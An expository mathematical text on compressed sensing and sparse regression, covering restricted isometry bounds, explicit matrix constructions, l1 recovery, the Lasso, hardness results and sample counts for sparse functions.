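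The standard theory assumes a bounded orthonormal system. Orthonormal means that, over the distribution of the sample points, each $\varphi_j$ has mean square 1 and the product of two different candidates averages to zero. Bounded means that no candidate ever exceeds a constant K in absolute value:

$$|\varphi_j(x)| \le K \quad\text{for all } j \text{ and } x.$$

Waves satisfy this with K = 1, and so do products of independent random-sign inputs, as in the example of 142 inputs with 10,011 pairwise products.

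Orthonormality makes the squared length of Aw/√n correct on average, but individual samples can be far from the average. Ten waves with equal weights and total squared weight 1 can all peak at the same point, where f² reaches 10 although its mean is 1. In general f² can be as large as K²k. This reduces the exponent in the bound for a single vector from order nδ² to order nδ²/(K²k). With this weaker bound, the Gaussian proof would give n of order K²k² log(d/k). To avoid the factor k², theorists had to replace the simple union bound with more efficient ways of covering the sparse vectors.

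The best general result, as Chou and colleagues state it, is that

$$n \ge C\,\frac{K^2}{\delta^2}\,k\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{Kk}{\delta}\right)\log(ed)$$

random samples give the RIP with high probability. *Fourier Ratio Bounds and Sensitivity to Sensor Placement* (2026) relies on a bound of the same form for recovering functions from sensor readings. For constant K and δ, this is about k log²(k) log(d). For ten pairwise products out of 10,011, the expression is about 490, compared with 69 for k log(d/k), leaving out constants in both cases.

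The factor K² is unavoidable in general. Divide an interval into d equal cells, and let $\varphi_j$ equal √d on cell j and zero elsewhere. These functions are orthonormal with K = √d. If f is one of these functions, every sample outside its cell is zero, and it takes about d = K² samples to hit the cell, even though f is 1-sparse.

K can also grow with the complexity of the candidates. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, we must multiply each input by √3 to give it mean square 1, so a product of m different inputs has K² = 3ᵐ, which is 9 for pairs and 59,049 for products of ten. With Gaussian inputs the products are unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

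Candidates are often not orthonormal under the data distribution. *The devil in the (de)tails* (2026) replaces K² with K²/a, where a is the smallest mean square that a weighted sum of candidates can have when its squared weights add up to 1. If two candidates are nearly identical, their difference is nearly zero, so a is close to zero and more samples are required. The paper proves that the measurements satisfy a condition that is slightly weaker than the RIP but still guarantees recovery.

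The RIP gives a uniform guarantee. A non-uniform guarantee, which covers one fixed function, needs only order k log d samples when K is constant, or about 92 in the example, ignoring constant factors. *A Nonadaptive Sparse Fourier Transform in Every Dimension* (2026) cites algorithms for a fixed signal that use nearly k log d samples and run in time proportional to k times a power of log d, so they never read most of the signal.

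### How many logarithms Fourier and Hadamard matrices need

Much of the research on sampled rows has concerned two kinds of matrix, the discrete Fourier matrix and the Hadamard matrix. The discrete Fourier matrix contains the values of d waves at d evenly spaced points. A Hadamard matrix has orthogonal columns, and every entry is +1 or −1. In the standard example, we label the rows and columns with strings of bits, and the entry in row u and column v is −1 if the number of positions where u and v both have a 1 is odd, and +1 otherwise. The Fourier matrix and this Hadamard matrix both have fast multiplication algorithms and need almost no storage, unlike a Gaussian matrix.

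Candes and Tao showed that order k log⁶ d random rows of the Fourier matrix are enough for the RIP. Over ten years, several groups lowered this bound, and Haviv and Regev proved that k log²(k) log(d) is enough. Many researchers suspected that the correct order was k log d for all such matrices.

Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues (2019), in *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices*, proved that the Hadamard matrix needs more sampled rows. Label the positions of a vector by bit strings, suppose k is a power of 2, and let V be a set of k strings that is closed under addition modulo 2. The vector with ones at the positions in V and zeros elsewhere is k-sparse. Its Hadamard transform is nonzero only at the d/k strings that share an even number of ones with every member of V. If none of the corresponding rows is sampled, all measurements of the vector are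 zero and no algorithm can recover it.

A random row misses the d/k positions with probability 1 − 1/k, so n rows all miss them with probability about $e^{-n/k}$. This is small for one V, but there are roughly $2^{\log_2 k\,\cdot\,\log_2(d/k)}$ such sets. On average, at least one set escapes all the rows until n is of order

$$k\,\log k\,\log(d/k).$$

Błasiok and colleagues checked that the escapes of different sets are nearly independent, which lets them turn this average into a statement about a typical draw. For d = 8,192 and k = 8, there are about 3.3 billion sets, and the expected number that escape stays above one until n is about 164, whereas k log(d/k) is 55. The theorem itself doesn't cover matrices this small, because its condition on k and d, as stated, can hold only when d exceeds about 10⁵⁴.

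When d is prime, the discrete Fourier matrix has no comparable supply of bad vectors, because the only subsets of positions closed under addition are zero alone and the whole set. The best lower bound that Błasiok and colleagues cite for Fourier matrices is of order k log d, and they say it is widely conjectured that this many rows are enough.

Burstein, Iosevich and Krause (2026), in *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent*, proved that, for fixed δ, order k log(k) log(d/k) random rows are enough for the restricted isometry property. Their result holds for any square matrix with orthogonal columns and entries of equal absolute value, which includes Fourier matrices of every size. It removes one factor of log k from the earlier bound and, for Hadamard matrices, matches the lower bound of Błasiok and colleagues wherever that bound applies.

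Their proof replaces the net with a count of prediction errors. For each sparse vector, they keep a running guess at its entries and use it to predict roughly how large each measurement will be. When a prediction is wrong, they record the error and correct the guess. Each correction reduces a relative entropy that measures the guess's distance from the truth and starts at no more than log(2ed/k). Correcting errors on large measurements reduces it most, so few such errors can occur. The lists of corrections are therefore short, and the union bound only needs to cover the possible lists.

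The theorem's bound depends on the number of columns in the full square matrix, so it can be loose when the dictionary contains only a small fraction of them. For example, the 10,011 pairwise products of 142 signs are columns of a Hadamard matrix with 2¹⁴² columns. The theorem would give a factor of about 98, whereas the general bound has log d, which is about 9.

### Checking a given matrix

All of these results hold with high probability over a random draw of the matrix. Checking whether a particular matrix has the RIP is NP-hard in general, as Bandeira and colleagues note. The obvious method computes the eigenvalues for every choice of k columns, and the running example has 2.7 × 10³³ such choices.

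Cheap tests exist, but they certify much less than is true. The best known uses the coherence μ, the largest inner product in absolute value between two different columns of length 1. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, every eigenvalue of a Gram matrix with ones on the diagonal differs from 1 by at most the sum of the off-diagonal entries in some row, taken in absolute value. This gives

$$\delta_k \le (k-1)\mu.$$

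Computing the coherence μ takes only d²/2 inner products. A Gaussian matrix with 10,000 columns and the 2,100 rows of the sharp threshold has a coherence of about 0.13. For order 20, this bounds the restricted isometry constant by 19 × 0.13, or about 2.5. The RIP needs a constant below 1, so this test can't confirm the property, although the matrix very likely has it.

Tests more elaborate than coherence can guarantee recovery of somewhat less sparse vectors. For a random Fourier matrix with 230 rows, *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via $\ell_1$ Minimization* (2008) reports that coherence guaranteed l1 recovery of every 4-sparse vector and a convex optimisation test guaranteed it for every 9-sparse vector. A search for counterexamples showed that l1 recovery fails for some vectors with more than 19 nonzero entries.

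### Matrices without randomness

Random matrices have the restricted isometry property with overwhelming probability, but it is hard to construct a specific matrix that does, and Tao posed this as an open problem in 2007. A construction is explicit if a deterministic algorithm can compute its entries in polynomial time, for arbitrarily large n and with d growing faster than n. Constructions are compared by the largest exponent α for which $\delta_k$ tends to zero when k is about $n^\alpha$. Random matrices achieve α = 1, up to lower-order factors.

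Coherence gives α = 1/2. For a prime p, one can build a column of length p from a polynomial f by setting its entries to $e^{2\pi i f(x)/p}/\sqrt p$ for x = 0, …, p − 1. A theorem of Weil implies that two such columns, from different polynomials of bounded degree with f(0) = 0, have an inner product of order 1/√p. With n = p, the Gershgorin bound makes $\delta_k$ small as long as k is well below √n. No choice of columns can take this method further, because the Welch bound says that d unit vectors in n dimensions have coherence at least

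$$\sqrt{\frac{d-n}{n(d-1)}},$$

which is close to 1/√n when d is much larger than n.

Bourgain and four co-authors went beyond the square root in 2011 by using cancellation between positive and negative inner products, which Gershgorin's theorem does not account for. Their exponent was 1/2 + 5.51 × 10⁻²⁸, and later refinements raised it to 1/2 + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸. For a matrix with a million rows, the improved exponent makes k only about one part in a million larger than the square root would.

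In November 2026, Kümmerle and Mixon raised the exponent to 2/3 in *Explicit restricted isometries with $k = m^{2/3 - o(1)}$*, where m is the number of rows. They gave up low coherence by allowing a few pairs of columns to have large inner products, of order $n^{-1/3}$. All other pairs have inner products of order $n^{-2/3}$. For those pairs, Gershgorin's bound is about $k\,n^{-2/3}$, which is small when k is well below $n^{2/3}$.

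Kümmerle and Mixon draw a graph that joins two columns whenever their inner product is large. If every set of $s \le k$ columns contains at most about $s^{3/2}$ joined pairs, the large inner products add at most about $\sqrt k\,n^{-1/3}$ to $\delta_k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is again small when $k$ is well below $n^{2/3}$. The problem then becomes finding a graph without dense clusters.

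Kümmerle and Mixon take their graph from finite geometry. Its vertices are lists of four numbers modulo a prime p, and two vertices are joined if their difference (x, y, z, r) satisfies x² + y² + z² = r² modulo p. The graph yields a matrix with about p³ rows and p⁴ columns, but some sets of vertices are too dense. A theorem of Zahl shows that this happens only when many vertices lie on certain lines or certain pairs of conic curves. They avoid such sets by keeping only the vertices whose fourth number equals a particular cubic polynomial in the other three, plus one of a few constants. For each constant, a line or conic can then contain only a handful of the remaining vertices.

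The AI model GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in a single attempt. Kümmerle and Mixon then identified the general method behind the proof, proved the method's limits and checked their theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

One of the limits applies to any proof that uses only the absolute values of the inner products. Let Δ be the largest error such a proof could allow on k columns, treating every inner product as positive. On average, the squared inner products of one column with all the others add up to at least d/n − 1. The k − 1 largest in each row contribute at most Δ² to this sum. Each of the others is at most $\Delta/\sqrt{k-1}$, and the average inner product is at most Δ/(k − 1), so together they contribute at most about $d\Delta^2/k^{3/2}$. When d is much larger than n, these facts together force

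$$\Delta^2 \gtrsim \frac{k^{3/2}}{n}.$$

Such a proof therefore can't go beyond $k = n^{2/3}$, and a proof that accounts for signs can't either if it uses their matrix. Going further will require different matrices, and probably a way to combine the new method with the cancellation that Bourgain and his co-authors used.

The result is theoretical for now, and an engineer who needs the RIP is still better off with a random matrix. The number of columns exceeds the number of rows only by a factor that grows like log p, while a compressed sensing matrix typically has many times more columns than rows. The proof also takes k to be p²/(log p)⁶, which is about 1 for a million rows.

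### Why ordinary training data rarely has the property

A data set has the RIP only if every small group of its inputs is nearly uncorrelated. If we centre each column of the data matrix and scale it to length 1, the inner product of two columns is the correlation between those two inputs, and $\delta_2$ is the largest absolute correlation. Since $\delta_{2k}$ is at least $\delta_2$, a single pair of inputs with correlation 0.8 is enough to put $\delta_{2k}$ above $1/\sqrt2$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often have correlations above 0.8, and so do genes that the same mechanism switches on and off.

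Weak correlations can add up to the same effect. If all the inputs share a common trend that gives every pair a correlation of 0.2, the Gram matrix of any 20 columns has one eigenvalue of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 and nineteen of 0.8. Even after rescaling the whole matrix to bring these eigenvalues as close to 1 as possible, $\delta_{20}$ is 0.71, just above $1/\sqrt2$.

Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the inputs are correlated in the population. As the number of examples grows, $\delta_{2k}$ converges to its population value, which is too large. Transforming the inputs could make them uncorrelated, but each new input would be a mixture of the old ones, so a function that depends on ten of the old inputs would generally depend on most of the new ones.

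For this reason, statisticians usually assume less about regression data. Dong and colleagues describe one such weaker assumption, the sparse Riesz condition, which requires the eigenvalues for small groups of columns to lie between two positive constants that need not be near 1. The data with correlation 0.2 satisfy it for groups of 20 columns, with constants 0.8 and 4.8.

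## Why minimising the l1 norm finds the sparse answer

A matrix with the restricted isometry property keeps sparse vectors apart, but that alone does not tell us how to compute w from its measurements. The direct approach is to look for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries:

$$\min_z \|z\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az = y.$$

This problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero entries with the l1 norm:

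$$\min_z \|z\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az = y.$$

This is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. To put it in that form, we write each unknown as $z_j = p_j - q_j$ with $p_j, q_j \ge 0$, and minimise the sum of all the p's and q's. If both $p_j$ and $q_j$ were positive, we could reduce the sum by lowering both by the same amount, without changing z. At the minimum, one of them is therefore zero, and the sum equals the l1 norm. Fast algorithms for linear programs have existed for decades. OpenAI has announced one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits in A and y, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

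### Why the l1 norm favours zeros

With one linear equation in two unknowns, the solutions form a line. The points with l2 norm at most r form a disc, and the points with l1 norm at most r form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As r grows from zero, each shape first touches the line at a solution with the smallest norm. The disc touches at the point of the line nearest to zero, where usually both coordinates are nonzero. The diamond touches at a corner, where one coordinate is zero, unless the line is parallel to one of its sides. In higher dimensions, the l1 ball also has edges and faces on which many coordinates are zero.

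For an example with two equations and three unknowns, take

$$z_1 + z_3 = 1, \qquad z_2 + z_3 = 1.$$

The solutions are (t, t, 1 − t) for any number t. The l1 norm is 2|t| + |1 − t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 1). The squared l2 norm is 2t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/3, giving (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The l2 solution has three nonzero entries, although one is enough.

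The l1 solution always tends to have zeros, but they can be in the wrong places. Change the equations to

$$z_1 + 3z_3 = 3, \qquad z_2 + z_3 = 0.$$

The only 1-sparse solution is (3, 0, 0), with l1 norm 3, but basis pursuit returns (0, −1, 1), with l1 norm 2. The outcomes differ because A sends different vectors to zero in the two examples. In the first example, they are the multiples of (1, 1, −1), whose largest entry accounts for a third of the l1 norm. In the second, they are the multiples of (3, 1, −1), whose largest entry accounts for three fifths.

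### The null space theorem

Write $h_S$ for the vector that agrees with h on a set S of positions and is zero elsewhere, and $S^c$ for the remaining positions. A matrix has the null space property of order k if

$$\|h_S\|_1 < \|h_{S^c}\|_1$$

for every nonzero h with Ah = 0 and every set S of k positions. In other words, no k entries of h hold half or more of its l1 norm. The theorem states that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector from exact measurements if and only if A has this property.

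Suppose A has the property, w is zero outside S, and z is another vector with the same measurements. Then h = w − z is nonzero and Ah = 0. Since w has no entries outside S, $h_{S^c} = -z_{S^c}$, and therefore

$$\|w\|_1 \le \|w - z_S\|_1 + \|z_S\|_1 = \|h_S\|_1 + \|z_S\|_1 < \|h_{S^c}\|_1 + \|z_S\|_1 = \|z\|_1.$$

So every other solution has a larger l1 norm than w. Conversely, suppose the property fails for some h and S. Since Ah = 0, the vectors $h_S$ and $-h_{S^c}$ have the same measurements. The vector $h_S$ is k-sparse, but its l1 norm is at least as large as that of $-h_{S^c}$, so basis pursuit isn't guaranteed to return it.

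The condition involves only the matrix. If basis pursuit recovers all vectors on a given support, it does so whether their nonzero entries are large or tiny.

### From restricted isometry to the null space property

Bandeira and colleagues prove that a matrix has the null space property of order k if $\delta_{2k}$, written δ below, is less than 1/3. They first bound the inner product of Au and Av, where u and v are k-sparse unit vectors with no nonzero positions in common. The vectors u + v and u − v both have squared length 2, so the RIP puts the squared lengths of A(u + v) and A(u − v) between 2(1 − δ) and 2(1 + δ). The inner product of Au and Av is a quarter of the difference between these two squared lengths, so its absolute value is at most δ.

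Now take a nonzero h with Ah = 0 and cut it into blocks in order of decreasing size: $h_0$ holds the k largest entries, $h_1$ the next k, and so on. Since $Ah_0 = -\sum_{j\ge1} Ah_j$,

$$(1-\delta)\|h_0\|_2^2 \le \|Ah_0\|_2^2 = -\sum_{j\ge1}\langle Ah_0, Ah_j\rangle \le \delta\,\|h_0\|_2\sum_{j\ge1}\|h_j\|_2.$$

No entry of a block exceeds the average size of the entries in the block before it. This gives $\|h_j\|_2 \le \|h_{j-1}\|_1/\sqrt k$, and so the last sum is at most $\|h\|_1/\sqrt k$. The l1 norm of $h_0$ is at most √k times its l2 norm, so

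$$\|h_0\|_1 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\|h\|_1.$$

For δ < 1/3 the fraction is below one half. Since no other k positions hold more of the l1 norm than $h_0$ does, this proves the property.

Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, replaced the blocks with something less wasteful. They showed that any vector with entries of size at most α and l1 norm at most kα is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors, whose entries also have size at most α. This lets them apply the RIP to the tail of h without losing as much, and it raises the condition to

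$$\delta_{2k} < \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.707.$$

The constant $1/\sqrt2$ can't be any larger, because for every ε > 0 and every k ≥ 5/ε, there is a matrix with $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2 + \varepsilon$ for which basis pursuit fails to recover some k-sparse vector. By the sharp threshold for Gaussian matrices in the previous section, raising the constant from 1/3 to 1/√2 cuts the number of measurements in the running example from about 8,100 to about 2,100.

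### Noise and approximate sparsity

With noise of l2 norm at most η, the estimate ŵ is, as before, the vector of smallest l1 norm that fits the measurements to within η. The error v = ŵ − w then need not satisfy Av = 0, but $\|Av\|_2$ is at most 2η because w fits them to within η as well. The proof therefore needs a version of the null space property that covers all vectors:

$$\|v_S\|_1 \le \rho\,\|v_{S^c}\|_1 + \tau\,\|Av\|_2, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

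The condition $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$ implies this too, as Chou and colleagues explain. Let S hold the k largest entries of w. Since the l1 norm of ŵ is no larger than that of w, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|v_{S^c}\|_1 \le \|v_S\|_1 + 2\sigma_k(w)_1.$$

Combining the two inequalities bounds the total error:

$$\|\hat w - w\|_1 \le \frac{2(1+\rho)}{1-\rho}\,\sigma_k(w)_1 + \frac{4\tau}{1-\rho}\,\eta.$$

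Cai and Zhang give explicit constants for the error in l2 norm. When w is exactly k-sparse, their bound is

$$\|\hat w - w\|_2 \le \frac{2\sqrt{2(1+\delta)}}{1-\sqrt2\,\delta}\;\eta.$$

The factor in front of η is about 5 for δ = 0.25, 12 for δ = 0.5 and 370 for δ = 0.7. A matrix that barely meets the condition therefore gives exact recovery from noiseless data, but its guarantee for noisy data is nearly useless.

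### How many Gaussian measurements basis pursuit needs

In practice, basis pursuit succeeds with far fewer than 2,100 measurements. In an experiment with d = 100, Bandeira and colleagues tried every combination of n and k with k ≤ n. For each one they drew 50 random sparse vectors and Gaussian matrices, and counted a recovery as successful if the relative error was below 10⁻⁵. As n increases for a given k, basis pursuit jumps from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Donoho and Tanner calculated where this jump occurs for large Gaussian matrices, and it is now named after them.

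We can locate the jump without the RIP by fixing a single w. Call h a descent direction if a small enough step from w along h does not increase the l1 norm. These directions form a cone, and basis pursuit recovers w exactly when no nonzero vector in the cone satisfies Ah = 0. For a Gaussian matrix, the vectors with Ah = 0 form a random subspace of dimension d − n, and the chance that it contains a nonzero vector from the cone depends on the cone's size. We can measure that size by the Gaussian width ω, the average over standard Gaussian vectors g of the largest inner product between g and a unit vector in the cone. For a subspace of dimension m, ω² is about m, so ω² acts as an effective dimension. A theorem of Gordon implies that basis pursuit fails with probability at most about $e^{-(\sqrt n - \omega)^2/2}$ when √n exceeds ω.

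To bound the width, take a vector u that equals τ times the sign of $w_j$ on the support and lies between −τ and τ elsewhere. Its inner product with any descent direction is zero or negative. So for a unit vector h in the cone, g·h ≤ (g − u)·h ≤ ‖g − u‖₂. Choosing u as close to g as possible and averaging gives

$$\omega^2 \le k(1+\tau^2) + (d-k)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|g_1|-\tau,\,0)^2\big],$$

where $g_1$ is a single standard Gaussian. A larger τ costs more on the support and less everywhere else. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) sets τ² = 2 log(d/k), which makes the first term 2k log(d/k) + k and the second one small. With a slightly finer calculation, *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) finds that

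$$2k\log\frac dk + \frac54k + 1$$

Gaussian measurements are enough. In the running example this is 152, about a fourteenth of what the RIP asks for.

This bound is slightly loose. Choosing τ numerically, at about 2.6, lowers the bound on ω² to 95, which is close to where the jump occurs. Gordon's theorem then gives a failure probability below 4% with 152 measurements. Noise moderately raises the number of measurements needed. With about 270 measurements, and A scaled so that its columns have length about 1, the same theory guarantees an l2 error below 8η, with a similar chance of failure.

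Part of the gap between 152 and 2,100 arises because 152 measurements suffice for one fixed vector, while the RIP's figure of 2,100 covers all sparse vectors at once. Bandeira and colleagues also apply Gordon's theorem to the set of all unit vectors that violate the null space property. Their bound on the set's width is the average length of the k largest entries of g plus √k times the average size of the next largest. In the running example, these two terms are about 11.3 and 10.4. About 610 measurements are then enough to recover every 10-sparse vector with probability 99%, so the RIP is pessimistic even for a uniform guarantee.

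### The Lasso and its error rate

Statisticians usually work with random noise whose size they don't know exactly, and they put the l1 norm into the objective instead of limiting the misfit. The Lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|Az-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that w is k-sparse, the columns of A have length √n, and the noise e has independent Gaussian entries of variance σ². The noise then has a small chance correlation with every input. The largest of these, the largest entry of $A^Te/n$ in absolute value, is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d/n}$, and λ should be at least twice that so that the penalty outweighs it.

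The Lasso's objective is no larger at ŵ than at w. Writing this out for the error v = ŵ − w, with S the support of w, gives

$$\frac1n\|Av\|_2^2 \le 3\lambda\|v_S\|_1 - \lambda\|v_{S^c}\|_1.$$

Since the left side can't be negative, the error outside the support has at most three times the l1 norm of the error on it. If A doesn't shrink such vectors too much, so that $\|Av\|_2^2/n \ge \gamma\|v\|_2^2$ for some γ > 0, then $\|v\|_2 \le 3\lambda\sqrt k/\gamma$. With λ at the level above, the squared error is at most of order

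$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

The constant γ is the restricted eigenvalue. It replaces the RIP here, and it only has to be positive, not close to 1. Least squares on the true support would have an error of order σ²k/n, so not knowing the support increases the error by a factor of log d, about 9 in the running example. Under the RIP, Cai and Zhang prove the same rate for the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the Lasso that minimises the l1 norm subject to a limit on the correlation between each input and the residual.

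The Lasso can have a small error without finding the right support. Wainwright showed in 2009 that for independent Gaussian inputs, it takes the Lasso about 2k log(d − k) examples to find the support, or 184 in the running example, provided the nonzero weights are large enough to stand out from the noise. With a fixed percentage fewer examples, it fails to find the support when d is large.

### Iterative soft thresholding

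A simple way to compute the Lasso solution is to alternate a gradient step on the squared error with a thresholding step, which moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets entries within t of zero to zero. In the first example above, with step size 1/3 and t = 0.1, the gradient step from zero gives (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is the l2 solution, and thresholding turns it into (0.23, 0.23, 0.57). Each further round lowers the first two entries by 0.033 and raises the third by the same amount. After eight rounds the first two are exactly zero, and the third then settles at 0.85 rather than 1 because of the penalty. A smaller t would bring it closer to 1 but take more rounds. Chou and colleagues note that each round has the form of a neural network layer, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple function of every entry. Engineers therefore "unroll" a fixed number of rounds into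 a network and train its matrices on typical signals, which often improves recovery considerably. In certain networks, covered in a later section, gradient descent can also approach the l1 solution without any thresholding step.

### What correlated inputs do to the Lasso

The guarantees weaken when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the function is $x_1 + x_2$, the two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and an irrelevant third input has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The covariance of the third input with the output is 1.2, while that of each relevant input is only 1. For every small λ, the Lasso gives the third input a weight of about 0.7λ, however many examples there are. In general, the Lasso can only be trusted to find the support if

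$$\left\|A_{S^c}^TA_S(A_S^TA_S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_S)\right\|_\infty < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The damage to predictions is slight, because the wrong weight shrinks along with λ as the number of examples grows.

Nearly identical inputs do more harm. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9999, their difference has a variance of only 0.0002. The restricted eigenvalue γ is then at most 0.0001, and the bound on the squared error, which contains 1/γ², grows by a factor of at least 10⁸. Predictions have a second guarantee, which doesn't involve γ. As Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, recall, the Lasso reaches mean squared prediction error ε with order

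$$\frac{\sigma^2\|w\|_1^2\log d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples for any correlations. That bound is good when the weights are small. But the function $70.7(x_1 - x_2)$, which has variance 1, has weights with an l1 norm of 141. For σ = ε = 1 and d = 10,000, the formula gives about 184,000 examples. Ordinary least squares, which ignores sparsity, needs only about as many as there are unknowns.

An easy remedy here is to add $x_1 - x_2$, rescaled to variance 1, as a separate input. The function then depends on one input with weight 1. Preconditioned versions of the Lasso apply changes of variables like this systematically and succeed on some designs where the plain Lasso provably fails.

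### Evidence that badly conditioned problems are hard

Trying every support takes only order k log d examples to predict well, whatever the correlations. However, according to *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024), no known polynomial-time algorithm predicts well with fewer than order d examples without further assumptions. For worst-case inputs, *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) shows that, under several conjectures in complexity theory, no algorithm is substantially faster than this brute-force search.

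Worst-case inputs may be very artificial, but *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives evidence that random inputs can be hard too. It starts from a problem about lattices, the grids of points formed by adding and subtracting a fixed set of basis vectors. Someone adds up the basis vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, and slightly perturbs the sum. The task is to find the signs.

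Splitting 100 unknown signs into ten blocks of ten turns the problem of finding them into sparse regression. Each block has 1,024 possible sign patterns, and each pattern becomes one input, for a total of 10,240 inputs. Ten extra equations, one per block, make the weights in each block sum to 1. A 10-sparse solution must then have exactly one nonzero weight in each block, and that weight identifies the block's sign pattern. The remaining rows of A are correlated Gaussian draws whose covariance depends on the lattice basis.

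The restricted eigenvalue of the resulting regression problem corresponds to the condition number of the lattice basis. If a fast algorithm's error depended much less on the restricted eigenvalue than the Lasso's does, it would solve this lattice problem at noise levels where the standard fast method, Babai's rounding, fails. Cryptographers believe that closely related lattice problems are hard, and recent encryption standards depend on that hardness. The argument does not show that every correlated design is hard, because preconditioning helps with some lattice bases and some regression problems.

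Known fast algorithms can match the best k-sparse fit if they may use order kκ nonzero entries instead of k. Here κ is the restricted condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest values of $\|Ah\|_2^2$ over sparse unit vectors h. In *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) proved that no fast algorithm can do this with order $k\kappa^{1-\gamma}$ entries for any fixed γ > 0, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, it is hard to tell a graph with a small, poorly connected set of vertices from one in which nearly all edges touching any set of that size lead out of it. A Gemini-based system at Google found the proof first.

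The proof turns the graph into a regression problem with one unknown per vertex. Each edge gives an equation that sets the unknowns at its two ends equal, and each vertex gives an equation that sets its unknown to a nonzero constant, the same for every vertex. A sparse vector that is constant on a set of vertices and zero elsewhere violates the equation of every edge leaving the set, so a good sparse fit identifies a set with few edges leaving it. In these problems even the best k-sparse vector leaves most of y unexplained, so the theorem is about approximating arbitrary data. Recovering a function that really is sparse could still be easier.

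An algorithm could also predict well with dense weights instead of sparse ones. Buhai and colleagues cover this case by a reduction from sparse principal component analysis, the search for a sparse direction of unusual variance. Their result suggests that fast algorithms need at least order k² examples, which is more than k log(d/k) for large k but far fewer than the order d that known algorithms need.

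Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that hard cases depend on an unlucky match between the support and the inputs. They allow any matrix A with suitably scaled columns, but choose the support of w at random. Their algorithm looks for a small set of reference inputs and rewrites every other input as a combination of these plus a remainder. If all inputs share a large common component, for example, one reference input can capture most of it. For most supports, the rewritten function has large weights only on the reference inputs, and the other weights have an l1 norm of order k. The algorithm can then predict well by combining least squares, which can handle a few known inputs with large weights, with the Lasso, which can handle many inputs with small weights.

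The number of examples needed grows like k⁴ log d, times a factor that depends only very weakly on the conditioning of A. At k = 10 and d = 10,000, k⁴ log d is about 92,000, which is more than the number of unknowns, so the result is useful only for much larger d. The guarantee also covers only typical supports, so it doesn't apply to a geneticist whose ten relevant genes all belong to one tightly correlated group.

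## Nonlinear sparse functions: few samples, much computation

Basis pursuit and the Lasso require the function to be linear in a known list of candidates. If the output depends on k inputs through an unknown nonlinear rule, a small number of examples can still determine the function, but finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Counting examples for juntas and parities

The bound for k-juntas given at the start, of order $(2^k + \log\binom{d}{k})/\varepsilon$ examples, comes from counting functions. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the inputs and $2^{2^k}$ ways to fill in a table with 2ᵏ rows, so there are at most $\binom{d}{k}2^{2^k}$ juntas, as *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) notes. Suppose the learner picks any junta that agrees with all n examples. A junta that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with all of them with probability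 at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Adding this up over all juntas, the chance that a bad one survives is below δ when

$$n \ge \frac1\varepsilon\left(\log\binom{d}{k} + 2^k\log 2 + \log\frac1\delta\right).$$

For d = 10,000, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 7,900 examples, of which 7,100 are due to the table. The argument works for any distribution of inputs, as long as the learner is tested on the same distribution. Even a learner who can choose the inputs needs on the order of 2ᵏ + log d examples, according to *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007), because any row of the table the learner hasn't seen could hold either value.

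A k-sparse parity is the product of k inputs that are each +1 or −1. The learner knows this rule and only has to find which k inputs it uses. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidates. Each label supplies one bit, so 14 labels can distinguish at most 16,384 candidates, and the learner needs at least 15.

Uniformly random examples come close to this minimum. The product of two different parities is the parity of the inputs in exactly one of their supports, so it equals +1 half the time. A wrong candidate therefore agrees with each label with probability 1/2, and after n labels an average of 19,599/2ⁿ wrong candidates remain. That average is 0.6 after 15 labels and less than 0.01 after 21. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, there are 2.7 × 10³³ candidates, but 118 labels bring the average below 0.01.

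### Smooth functions of real inputs

If the inputs are real numbers, the table has infinitely many rows, and learning is possible only if the function varies smoothly. Yang and Tokdar (2014), in *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, considered noisy examples of a function that depends on k of d inputs and has smoothness α, which roughly means α bounded derivatives. They calculated the minimax risk, the smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee for all such functions. For noise of variance 1, and leaving out constants that depend on k and α, it is

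$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+k)} + \frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

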